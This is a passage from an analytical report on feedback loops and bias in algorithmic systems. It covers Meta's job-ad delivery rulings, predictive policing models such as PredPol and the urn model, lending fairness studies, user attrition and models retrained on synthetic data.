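Some restrictions on advertisers remained after that date. On 9 July 2026 Meta's terms still required US advertisers to declare housing, job and financial adverts as a special category, according to the *Provision record* of ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies. Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation says the age range for such adverts is generally fixed at 18 to 65 and over. Both rules concern targeting, so neither shows whether Meta still adjusts bids to balance the audience.

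### Decisions in the Netherlands and France

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on a complaint from Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in prohibited indirect discrimination by gender when showing job adverts to Dutch users. Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. The institute also said that the company should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, as Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

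Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, the company acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses gender, age, interests and location to decide who sees an advert. The tests also found differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination.

France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that Facebook's system for distributing job adverts treats users differently because of their gender and is indirect discrimination, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Meta rejected the ruling on 4 November, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports.

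Neither body can fine Meta or force it to comply. Anadolu Ajansı's article, published a year after the French decision, reports no change to the algorithm in response to either decision.

### US policy since 2025 and the Washington lawsuit

In April 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules, and HHS removed it from its Title VI rules.

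An executive order cannot change a statute, however, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Private claimants also still use the doctrine. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees cited it in a federal lawsuit accusing the company of using AI to choose whom to lay off. They say the process disproportionately selected people on medical, parental or family leave (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). Meta says that people made the decisions.

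Brody (2025) argues in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* that state consumer-protection laws can also help counter algorithmic discrimination as the federal government retreats. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in February 2025 under the District of Columbia's consumer-protection law. The group alleges that Facebook and Instagram steer adverts from for-profit colleges towards Black users and adverts from public colleges towards white users.

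Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the group had not shown intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused on 24 July 2025, in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She held that the complaint identified a specific practice, the use of the delivery algorithm, and connected it to a disparity in who sees which adverts.

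Meta also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. The judge refused to dismiss the case on this ground, because the alleged harm came from how Meta steered the adverts, not from what the colleges wrote. Other courts could apply the same reasoning to job and housing adverts, though a local trial court's ruling does not bind them.

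The judge called the discrimination claim against Meta an "archetypal allegation". At this stage she had to accept the group's factual claims as true, so her order allows the case to continue without deciding whether Meta discriminated. Brody overstates the ruling by writing that the court held Meta's conduct to be "archetypal" discrimination.

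## Predictive policing and records of discovered crime

Police officers can discover crimes only in the places they visit, just as a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If a department uses its records to decide where to patrol, the patrols then partly determine what enters the records. The choice of where to look is enough to create this feedback loop, while others depend on people's responses to decisions or on models learning from other models' output.

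Predictive policing is the use of past crime records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. The best-studied tool is PredPol, from a company founded in 2012. Almost 60 US cities used it by 2015, according to Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on each side and forecasts crime in each box for every shift:

predicted rate = (long-run rate in the box) + (a boost from each recent crime there, which fades with time)

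The formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. It uses the type, place and time of past crimes, but not race. Officers receive a map of the boxes with the highest predicted rates and patrol them between calls.

### Discovered and reported crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, distinguish incidents that officers discover on patrol from incidents that residents report, for example by calling 911. The loop runs through the discoveries:

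1. The software ranks areas by their recorded crime.
2. The department sends more patrols to the areas at the top.
3. Officers discover crimes there, while similar crimes elsewhere go unseen.
4. The discoveries enter the records and raise the predicted rate for the same areas.

The strength of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. Police usually record a car theft because the owner reports it, wherever the patrols are, but they usually record drug possession only if an officer finds the drugs.

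### A simulation with Oakland's drug arrests

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used drug crime in Oakland, California, to test what PredPol's published algorithm would do with police records. In 2010, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, both largely non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The researchers estimated actual drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly across the city than arrests, and varied mainly with population density.

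They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

In that result, the algorithm passed on a disparity already in the arrest data. There was no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which police found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those discoveries were added to the data used for later forecasts. The algorithm's estimates increasingly placed most crime in the areas it had already targeted.

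The 20% figure is an assumption. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police department. The survey estimates place drug use at people's homes, while drug crimes may happen elsewhere. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home, and that the loop would occur even if the estimates were wrong. The second point is correct, but the comparison between targeting and actual drug use does depend on the estimates.

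### Two areas with equal crime

Ensign and colleagues replaced the city with a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, each standing for a recorded crime. Every day:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

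The share of red balls is both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that the officer goes to A. The aim is for it to match A's true share of crime. The model starts with the generous assumption that the officer's chance of discovering a crime on a visit equals the area's true crime rate.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates, but the urn starts with three red balls and one black. The officer is three times as likely to visit A as B, and so is three times as likely to discover a crime there. On average, new balls are added in the same proportions as the old ones, so the estimate has no tendency to move towards the correct 50%.

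Chance moves the share up or down at first, when a single ball makes a large difference. As the urn fills, each new ball matters less, and the share settles at a value that depends on those early discoveries. Ensign and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that this value is a random draw from a beta distribution:

long-run share for A ~ Beta(red balls at the start, black balls at the start)

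With three red balls and one black, the long-run share of red balls averages 75% and has a one-in-eight chance of ending below 50%. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 300 red balls and 100 black, the share almost always ends between 70% and 80%. A longer history makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. If the officer instead chose an area by tossing a fair coin each day, each area's share of the records would converge on 50%.

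A simulation by Chapman and colleagues found something similar with PredPol itself. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that hot spots in this simulation became clearer over 48 days even when the simulated crime was random and uniform. No hot spots formed when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback. However, Semsar and colleagues note that limited police numbers might explain the hot spots as well as the model does, because only ten areas received patrols.

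### A difference of one percentage point

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A's true share of crime is 10 ÷ 21, or 47.6%. If x is the current share of red balls, then:

odds that the next new ball is red = x ÷ (1 − x) × (10 ÷ 11)

If the urn starts with equal numbers, 47.6% of new balls are red, which is exactly A's share of crime. But once the share of red balls in the urn falls to 47.6%, the officer visits A less often, and only 45.2% of new balls are red. The model counts the difference in crime twice, once when it chooses where to send the officer and again when it adds what the officer finds. New records always favour B more than the existing ones do, so the share for A keeps falling and, in the long run, all patrols go to B.

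The long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. If records never expire, the number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. Halving the ratio of red to black therefore takes about 2,000 times as many black balls (2¹¹ = 2,048). A system that discards old records changes faster, because recent discoveries make up more of its data. PredPol discards old records, but a one-point difference could still take years to produce a large error.

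### Adding residents' reports

Most departments also record crimes that residents report. Suppose that reports arrive at the true rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, wherever the officer is, and that discoveries and reports each have a weight of one-half. The expected additions each day are:

new records for A = 0.5 × 0.10 × x + 0.5 × 0.10

new records for B = 0.5 × 0.11 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × 0.11

The share stops moving when A's share of the new records equals x. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

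0.005x² − 0.11x + 0.05 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is x = 0.464.

| In the long run | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patrols | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| Discoveries per day, weighted | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Reports per day, weighted | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| Share of new records | 46.4% | 53.6% |

The feedback loop is now mild, with an error of 1.2 percentage points instead of 47.6. Reports supply about two-thirds of the new records and keep arriving from A even on days when no officer goes there. If discoveries had 90% of the weight, as they might for drug crimes, A's share would fall to 37.6%.

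These results all assume that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. If people in A distrust the police and report only half as much, reports there arrive at 5%, and A's long-run share with equal weights falls to 29.9%. Using the reports alone would give 31.3%, so most of the error now comes from the missing reports and very little from the loop.

Akpinar and colleagues studied this problem with artificial crime data for Bogotá, removing crimes to match each district's reporting rate. As Semsar and colleagues describe it, two forecasting models both predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported less. Using victims' reports instead of arrests can therefore weaken the feedback loop but still send patrols to the wrong places. The people harmed may then be victims in areas with too little policing.

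### Discarding some of the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards discoveries in proportion to how often the police visit an area. After the officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours. In an invented example, both areas have a crime rate of 10%, but the officer spends nine days out of ten in A.

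| Over 1,000 days | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a patrol | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 10 |
| Share of discoveries discarded | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The remaining records correctly show equal crime, but the department has discarded 82 of its 100 discoveries. It could instead keep them all and divide each area's total by the probability of a patrol there, which gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. The department does not discard reports, because they do not depend on patrols in this model.

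The researchers tested the correction with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents (609) to the area with the second most (379), and then to a randomly chosen area with seven. Based on estimated drug use, the top area should have received 56.7% of patrols in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second.

When the urn model used only discovered crime, it sent all patrols to the top area in both comparisons. Including reported crime reduced the error but did not remove it. With the correction, the patrol shares appeared to converge on the right values, whether or not the data included reported crime.

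The correction also works on PredPol without changing the software, because the department only has to filter the data it enters. In 300 simulated years, PredPol's ordinary forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct shares. The corrected forecasts still fluctuated, but around the correct shares.

These results depend on the same assumptions as the model. If officers search more people per visit in A than in B, they will discover more crime per visit in A, and the correction will treat this as a real difference in crime. The correction also doesn't remove bias from reports. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may not work if discoveries and reports do not follow true crime rates, and that there is considerable evidence of skewed reporting.

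The correction also requires every area to have some chance of being patrolled. The simulation sends an officer to an area chosen at random, and areas with higher predicted crime are more likely to be chosen. A department that patrols only the areas with the highest predicted crime has no discoveries from the others to reweight.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Simulations show what a feedback loop could do under stated assumptions. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) instead studied a field experiment in which Los Angeles police used the algorithm behind PredPol in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map marked with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, without the officers knowing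 which.

The table shows Black and Latino people's shares of all arrests of Black, Latino and white people in each division.

| Division | Black, analyst's map | Black, algorithm's map | Latino, analyst's map | Latino, algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 11.5% | 10.8% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| North Hollywood | 14.9% | 14.9% | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| Southwest | 66.4% | 67.3% | 29.7% | 30.0% |

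The differences are tiny and not statistically significant. But only about 3% of these arrests took place inside the boxes on analyst days, and 6% on algorithm days, so a change in who was arrested there would hardly affect the totals for a whole division.

Inside the boxes, police made roughly twice as many arrests on algorithm days as on analyst days. The algorithm had picked places with more reported crime, and arrests per reported crime were about the same or lower. In Southwest, Black people's share of arrests in the boxes was 70% on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. Across the three divisions, the researchers found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of these arrests, but with about 500 arrests in total, the test could have missed a moderate one.

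The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not greatly change the ethnic mix of arrests over a few months, but it could not show whether either map led to fair policing. Brantingham and colleagues say that their analysis gives no guidance on whether the arrests were systematically biased. They also had no figures for stops or searches that did not lead to an arrest.

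The trial was also not suited to finding a feedback loop. Days were randomly assigned to the algorithm or the analyst in the same divisions, so both kinds of patrol added to the same crime records, and any distortion that built up over time would have affected both maps. The algorithm also used only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues argue that most place-based systems work this way, so Lum and Isaac's drug arrests are a poor guide to them. They are less optimistic about systems that use arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

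PredPol grew out of research by Brantingham and others at UCLA, according to the American Mathematical Society, so the authors had an interest in the result. Their choice of reported crimes was still sensible, and it also makes the feedback loop mild in the urn model.

### Later evidence from the United States

Jabri studied a large US jurisdiction that she agreed not to name. In November 2019, two kinds of burglary were added to the list of crimes that PredPol used there, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to the police, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not told to patrol.

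Serious property and violent crime fell by almost 30% in the patrolled boxes, with no sign that it had moved to neighboring areas. There was weaker evidence that traffic incidents rose. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people for it did not fall significantly. The extra arrests in traffic incidents were disproportionately of Black people.

These results suggest that the feedback loop can either lower or raise a targeted box's ranking. If patrols prevent burglaries, the box produces fewer burglary records and drops down the ranking. But a system that counted traffic offences would send officers back to boxes where patrols had uncovered them. PredPol did not use traffic offences here, but it did use calls about gunshots, which rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, a large increase on an average of 0.49. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing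 to call when police are nearby, or that officers may hear the shots themselves. Either explanation would violate the urn model's assumption that reports do not depend on patrols.

Jabri had no data on where officers went. Her comparison also shows the effect of sending patrols to a place, and that effect might be the same if an analyst had chosen the place. Ratcliffe (2020) reported a randomised trial in Philadelphia that likewise found that patrols in marked cars reduced property crime in predicted areas, but the areas were so small that the trial had little statistical power.

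Baltimore has used predictive policing since about 2018. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with a high density of recorded crime, by simulating 300 days of patrols with the city's 2019 crime data. They tested eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any of it. PredPol detected more crime in seven settings and had a smaller racial gap in police share in five. Patrols became more concentrated over time with both approaches.

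The study concludes that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse over a longer period. In most settings, however, the racial gap in police share grew fastest under a hot-spot method that used only the past month of records. When the researchers included all types of crime, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found. A feedback loop exaggerates whatever differences the records contain, and the group it harms depends on the city and the type of crime. In the simulation, every crime had the same 40% chance of being reported, so the results do not show what would happen if some neighbourhoods reported a smaller share of crimes.

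### The EU's duty on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must remove or minimize the risk that a system's biased outputs will shape the data it later learns from, and take appropriate measures against any loops that remain. Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

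Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

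Even then, the duty may not apply to a tool like PredPol. The European Commission's examples of law-enforcement systems outside the high-risk list include software that predicts where and when burglaries are likely without linking the prediction to identifiable people. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are not strictly binding but are likely to influence regulators, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026).

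The Act treats predictions about individuals more strictly. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this ban also leaves out location-based forecasts that do not profile individuals. A police force in the EU could therefore retrain a burglary map on crimes its own patrols discovered without breaching either rule, although discrimination and data protection laws might still apply.

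## Lending and online services whose users respond to decisions

In the urn model of policing, patrols changed the crime records but not the people living in either area. Users, borrowers and job applicants often do change in response to a system. People may stop using a speech recogniser that keeps misrecognising their speech, and workers who expect to be refused a job may not train for it. A later model is then trained on different data or used to assess different people.

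### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that retrain on data from their current users. Standard training gives a small group little weight, so its members get more errors. Some of them leave, the next model has fewer of their examples, and the errors for those who remain increase. The size of each group follows the equation:

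users next round = (users now) × (share who stay) + (new users)

The share who stay falls as the group's error rises.

In an invented example, an app has one setting, which ranges from 0 to 1. Group A wants it at 0 and group B wants it at 1. In each round, the share of each group that leaves equals the squared distance between the setting and what the group wants, and 100 new people join each group. Training picks the setting that minimizes the average squared distance across all users, and that setting equals group B's share of the users.

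If each group has 400 users, the setting is 0.5, a quarter of each group leaves, and 100 new users replace them. If group A instead starts with 440 users and group B with 360, the setting is 0.45, and group B shrinks to 360 × (1 − 0.55²) + 100 ≈ 351 users in the next round.

| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Setting | Share of A leaving | Share of B leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 360 | 0.45 | 20% | 30% |
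| 5 | 529 | 292 | 0.36 | 13% | 42% |
| 10 | 776 | 178 | 0.19 | 3% | 66% |

The equal split is unstable, because the gap between the groups grows by about a quarter in each of the early rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that this instability occurs whenever improving the model for one group harms the others enough, given how sensitive users are to errors. Starting with equal errors does not prevent it, as the example shows. The groups' interests do not conflict in this way if the same model is best for all of them.

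In one simulation, two groups started at the same size, and a classifier was about equally accurate for both. One group eventually became slightly smaller by chance. In most runs, the classifier's accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

### The text-prediction experiment

The researchers also tested the idea with 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person retyped ten tweets with the help of a program that suggested the next word. The tweets were in either African-American English or Standard American English, and the programs had been trained on different mixtures of the two. Participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the program.

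Half of the programs used standard training and the other half used distributionally robust optimisation. This is related to the group DRO used for bird and hair classifiers, but it does not need group labels. The developer sets a threshold, and training minimises:

average of (loss above the threshold)²

Examples with a loss below the threshold don't count. An example whose loss exceeds the threshold by 0.4 counts four times as much as one whose loss exceeds it by 0.2, so a badly served group gets more weight even if nobody has identified it.

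Hashimoto and colleagues put the survey answers into the group-size equation to simulate later rounds. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

The ratings came from real people, but nobody left a service, and participants were copying tweets assigned to them instead of writing their own. The method also can't distinguish a neglected minority from faulty or malicious data, since both produce high losses. The researchers consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with high losses may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

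### When more loans lower credit scores

A lender could try to protect a disadvantaged group by approving the same share of applicants from every group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what such a rule would do to people's credit scores after one round of lending. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a refusal has no effect:

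expected change = 75 × (probability of repayment) − 150 × (probability of default)

A loan is therefore expected to raise the score of anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a repayment chance of at least 80% to break even. If it seeks only profit, it will refuse some people whom a loan would probably help, but it will not lower any group's average score.

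An equal-approval rule makes the bank accept more people from the group with lower scores. Suppose this group has 100 applicants, of whom 30 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The expected changes in their scores are +52.5, +18.75 and −60 points, respectively. The bank first approves the applicants who are most likely to repay.

| Applicants approved | Average change in the group's score |
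|---|---|
| 30 (no rule) | +15.8 |
| 50 | +19.5 |
| 70 | +7.5 |
| 90 | −4.5 |

The rule helps the group if it raises approvals from 30 to 50. Above about 56 approvals, the group gains less than it would have with no rule. At about 82, the group's average score does not change, and beyond that the score falls. For the lender at the start of this report, lowering the cut-off to approve everyone would reduce group B's average score by 15 points, while keeping the original cut-off would raise it by 21.

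The bank chooses the common approval rate that earns the most overall, so the rate depends partly on the sizes of the groups. If the disadvantaged group is small, bad loans to its members cost the bank less than turning away good customers from the larger group. The common rate will therefore be close to the rate the bank would choose for the larger group alone.

Another rule, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. Liu and colleagues proved that this rule can also help, stall or harm a disadvantaged group, and that neither rule is always better. Equal opportunity can lead to fewer loans for the group than having no rule.

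The researchers then applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, requiring equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity changed the average by about as much as having no rule. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and neither rule lowered the average. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers chose how many points a repayment or default would change a score, and they simulated the lending.

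The case against equal approvals is weaker if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, because it then lends them too little. Liu and colleagues showed that a fairness rule is more likely to help in that situation. Their model also leaves out what a bank could learn from the extra loans, which might correct an outdated score.

They suggest that a bank could instead aim directly for the largest rise in the group's average score, while limiting lost profit. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a training method that lets the user set the maximum probability of getting a model with unfair long-term effects. Both approaches need good information about what happens to people after a decision.

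### Low expectations that confirm themselves

In Liu's model, people's chances of repaying do not depend on how they expect the bank to treat them. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, analysed the opposite case, in which workers decide whether to gain a skill after considering how employers will judge them. Their argument has four main premises:

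1. Two groups of workers are identical at the start, with the same range of costs for becoming qualified.
2. Workers choose whether to qualify before they know which employer they will meet.
3. Employers see a worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker is qualified.
4. Every worker wants the better job, and employers want to give it only to qualified workers.

In a hypothetical example, the better job is worth an extra $10,000, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly across workers from $0 to $10,000. Half of qualified workers pass a test and half get an unclear result. Among unqualified workers, 20% get an unclear result and the rest fail. Employers promote workers with unclear results only if at least 80% of the workers with unclear results in their group are qualified. Employers begin with a high opinion of group A and a low opinion of group B.

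| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' response to an unclear result | Promote | Refuse |
| Chance of promotion if qualified | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of promotion if unqualified | 20% | 0% |
| Expected gain from qualifying | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Share who qualify | 80% | 50% |
| Share of unclear results that come from qualified workers | 91% | 71% |

Both opinions are correct, as the last row shows. Fewer workers in group B are qualified, but not because they have less ability. If employers promoted workers in group B whose results were unclear, 80% of that group would become qualified too. A model trained on these employers' records would make accurate predictions and keep the gap in place.

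Coate and Loury then consider a government rule requiring equal promotion rates, which can eliminate the stereotype or make it worse. In the example, employers promote 84% of group A and 25% of group B. If group B is less than about 12% of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to keep group A's standard and promote some people in group B who failed the test. Group B then has less reason to qualify. The process settles when employers promote three-quarters of those in group B who fail, the gain from qualifying is $2,000, and only 20% of group B qualify.

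This result depends on the model's assumptions. Workers who could look for a fairer employer would have a reason to qualify, and Coate and Loury acknowledge that competition might undermine false stereotypes. They also note that an employer who understood the process could experiment with different promotion standards for its own staff. Their model keeps wages fixed, though they doubt this affects the conclusion.

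Another objection is that the government could require equal standards instead of equal promotion rates, which would give both groups the same incentive. Coate and Loury rule this out because a regulator can't see everything an employer considers. This is less of a problem with an automated system if the regulator can inspect its inputs and cut-offs.

In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) created discrimination in a laboratory game where players acted as firms and workers, then subsidised firms for hiring the disadvantaged workers. Subsidies of different sizes and lengths had nearly the same effect and practically eliminated the discrimination. However, a subsidy is different from a required promotion rate, and ending discrimination while a policy is in force does not show that employers have permanently changed their beliefs.

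### Which part of the system each loop changes

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and identified five kinds of feedback loop, which differ in what a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system or applies | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
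| Individual | People's real characteristics | A loan affects someone's ability to repay later debts |
| Feature | The recorded facts about people | Repaying a loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model is trying to predict | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | The lender sees repayment only for approved applicants |

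Hashimoto's study shows a sampling loop, in which users leave the service, and Liu's shows a feature loop, in which credit scores change. Coate and Loury's workers are an example of the individual loop, because employers' low expectations leave them with fewer skills. The urn model describes a machine-learning model loop. None of the five types of loop covers changes in the person making the decision, who may adopt an AI's bias.

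The choice of remedy depends on why repayment data is missing. A lender could fill some of the gaps by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, but this would provide no data on people who have stopped applying.

Any of these loops can produce performative prediction, in which using a prediction changes the outcome being predicted. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes that result from its own use does not change it. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) treats Liu's delayed effects as a case of performative prediction.

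A stable model can still add a disparity. Suppose that 10% of borrowers in each of two groups would default at a lender's lowest interest rate, and that the lender charges more as predicted risk rises. Each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds a quarter of a point to the default rate in group A and half a point in group B, whose members have less savings. The stable predictions satisfy:

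group A: risk = 10% + 0.25 × risk, so risk = 13.3%

group B: risk = 10% + 0.5 × risk, so risk = 20%

Both predictions are now correct, so a test of accuracy would find nothing wrong. But the lender's own interest rates created the gap.

### Loops that reduce bias

Feedback can also correct a bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends a video to two groups who are equally interested in it. At first, the platform's records underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the platform made recommendations and recorded how people responded, this error shrank almost to zero.

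In another of their simulations, users who did not get a recommendation left, and new users tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The less interested group fell from 504 of the platform's 1,000 users to 89. Many of the people the platform had misjudged left, so it did not get the accurate new information about them that it had gained in the first loop.

*Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found a helpful feedback loop among human decision-makers in real lending. The data came from an Asian platform that made loans of about $450, usually to cover temporary needs. The platform randomly assigned each application to an employee, who decided whether to approve it. For people who had borrowed before, the employee could also see their repayment history.

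The researchers used repeat applications to separate two kinds of bias. Belief-based bias comes from an employee's assumptions about how a group repays, while preference-based bias comes from favouring one group regardless of repayment. Only belief-based bias should fade as the employee learns about a particular borrower. The researchers found that both kinds favoured women, and that the belief-based bias declined as employees saw more of a borrower's repayments.

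The platform had also approved every applicant for a period, which is rare in lending. The researchers therefore had repayment records for people whom employees would normally have refused, and used these records to estimate the results of different decisions. In the published version of the study, *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (2026), removing either bias made approvals fairer and raised profits, mainly because more men who would repay got loans.

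Machine-learning models trained on the employees' decisions inherited some of the bias, but generally less than the employees had. Removing the human biases from the training data made the models even fairer, especially for new applicants. Hu and colleagues suggest having people trained to be less biased assess new applicants and using machine learning for repeat applicants.

The applications, approvals and repayments in this study were real, but the researchers simulated the unbiased decisions and tested their models on past data. The platform did not use machine learning to assess applicants during the study and was only considering it at the time of the early version. The results therefore do not show whether borrowers would leave, reapply or repay differently if a model made the decisions. *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (Fu, Huang and Singh, 2021) also uses real loans, from the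 US site Prosper.com, to compare machine learning with human investors, but it does not follow borrowers through repeated rounds of algorithmic decisions either.

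## Models retrained on the output of earlier models

In the lending and online-service loops, a model's decisions changed what people did, and their behaviour changed the data. A model can also affect later training data more directly, by producing some of it. Data that a model produces is called synthetic data. If people use software to tag their photos and then post them online, the tags may end up in the training data for the next version of the software. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes this as model outputs polluting the training sets of later models.

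### A limit on the bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied the following process:

1. Train a model on examples that people have labelled.
2. Collect m new examples with labels from people and k new examples with labels from the current model.
3. Add both to the existing data, train a new model on all of it, and return to step 2.

They proved that the bias this process adds can have a limit, however many rounds it runs. Let δ (delta) be the most bias that one round of training can add, meaning the largest average difference between the bias in a model's predictions and the bias in its training data. Then:

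total added bias ≤ (m + k) ÷ m × δ

Suppose women are 60% of the people in a photo collection and δ is 0.02. The first model labels at most 62% of the people as women. If people and models each label half of the new photos, the limit is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so the share cannot exceed 64%. If models label nine photos for every one that people label, the limit is 10 × 0.02 = 0.20, and the share could reach 80%.

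There is a limit because human labels keep diluting the bias. Let d be the bias in the data after many rounds. Human labels add no new bias, and model labels have a bias of at most d + δ. In the worst case, d settles where:

d = k ÷ (m + k) × (d + δ)

Rearranging gives d = (k ÷ m) × δ. The next model can add another δ, which brings the total to (m + k) ÷ m × δ. In the nine-to-one case, 0.18 of the bias is in the data and training adds the other 0.02. If people stop labelling, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

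The proof assumes the mix of inputs stays fixed. This is plausible for a photo tagger, which probably doesn't affect what people photograph. It is false for a lender that never sees how refused applicants would have repaid, or for a service that loses the users it serves badly. People must also keep labeling in the same way, so the limit could fail if they began copying the model's tags. δ must hold for any labels the same inputs might have, and must not grow as the data does. Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from their first model alone, so their estimate can be too low.

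They also assumed a single model, a constant share of model-generated labels, and users who post every output. In practice, people choose which outputs to post, and models from several companies may learn from one another's outputs.

### Sampling instead of choosing the likeliest answer

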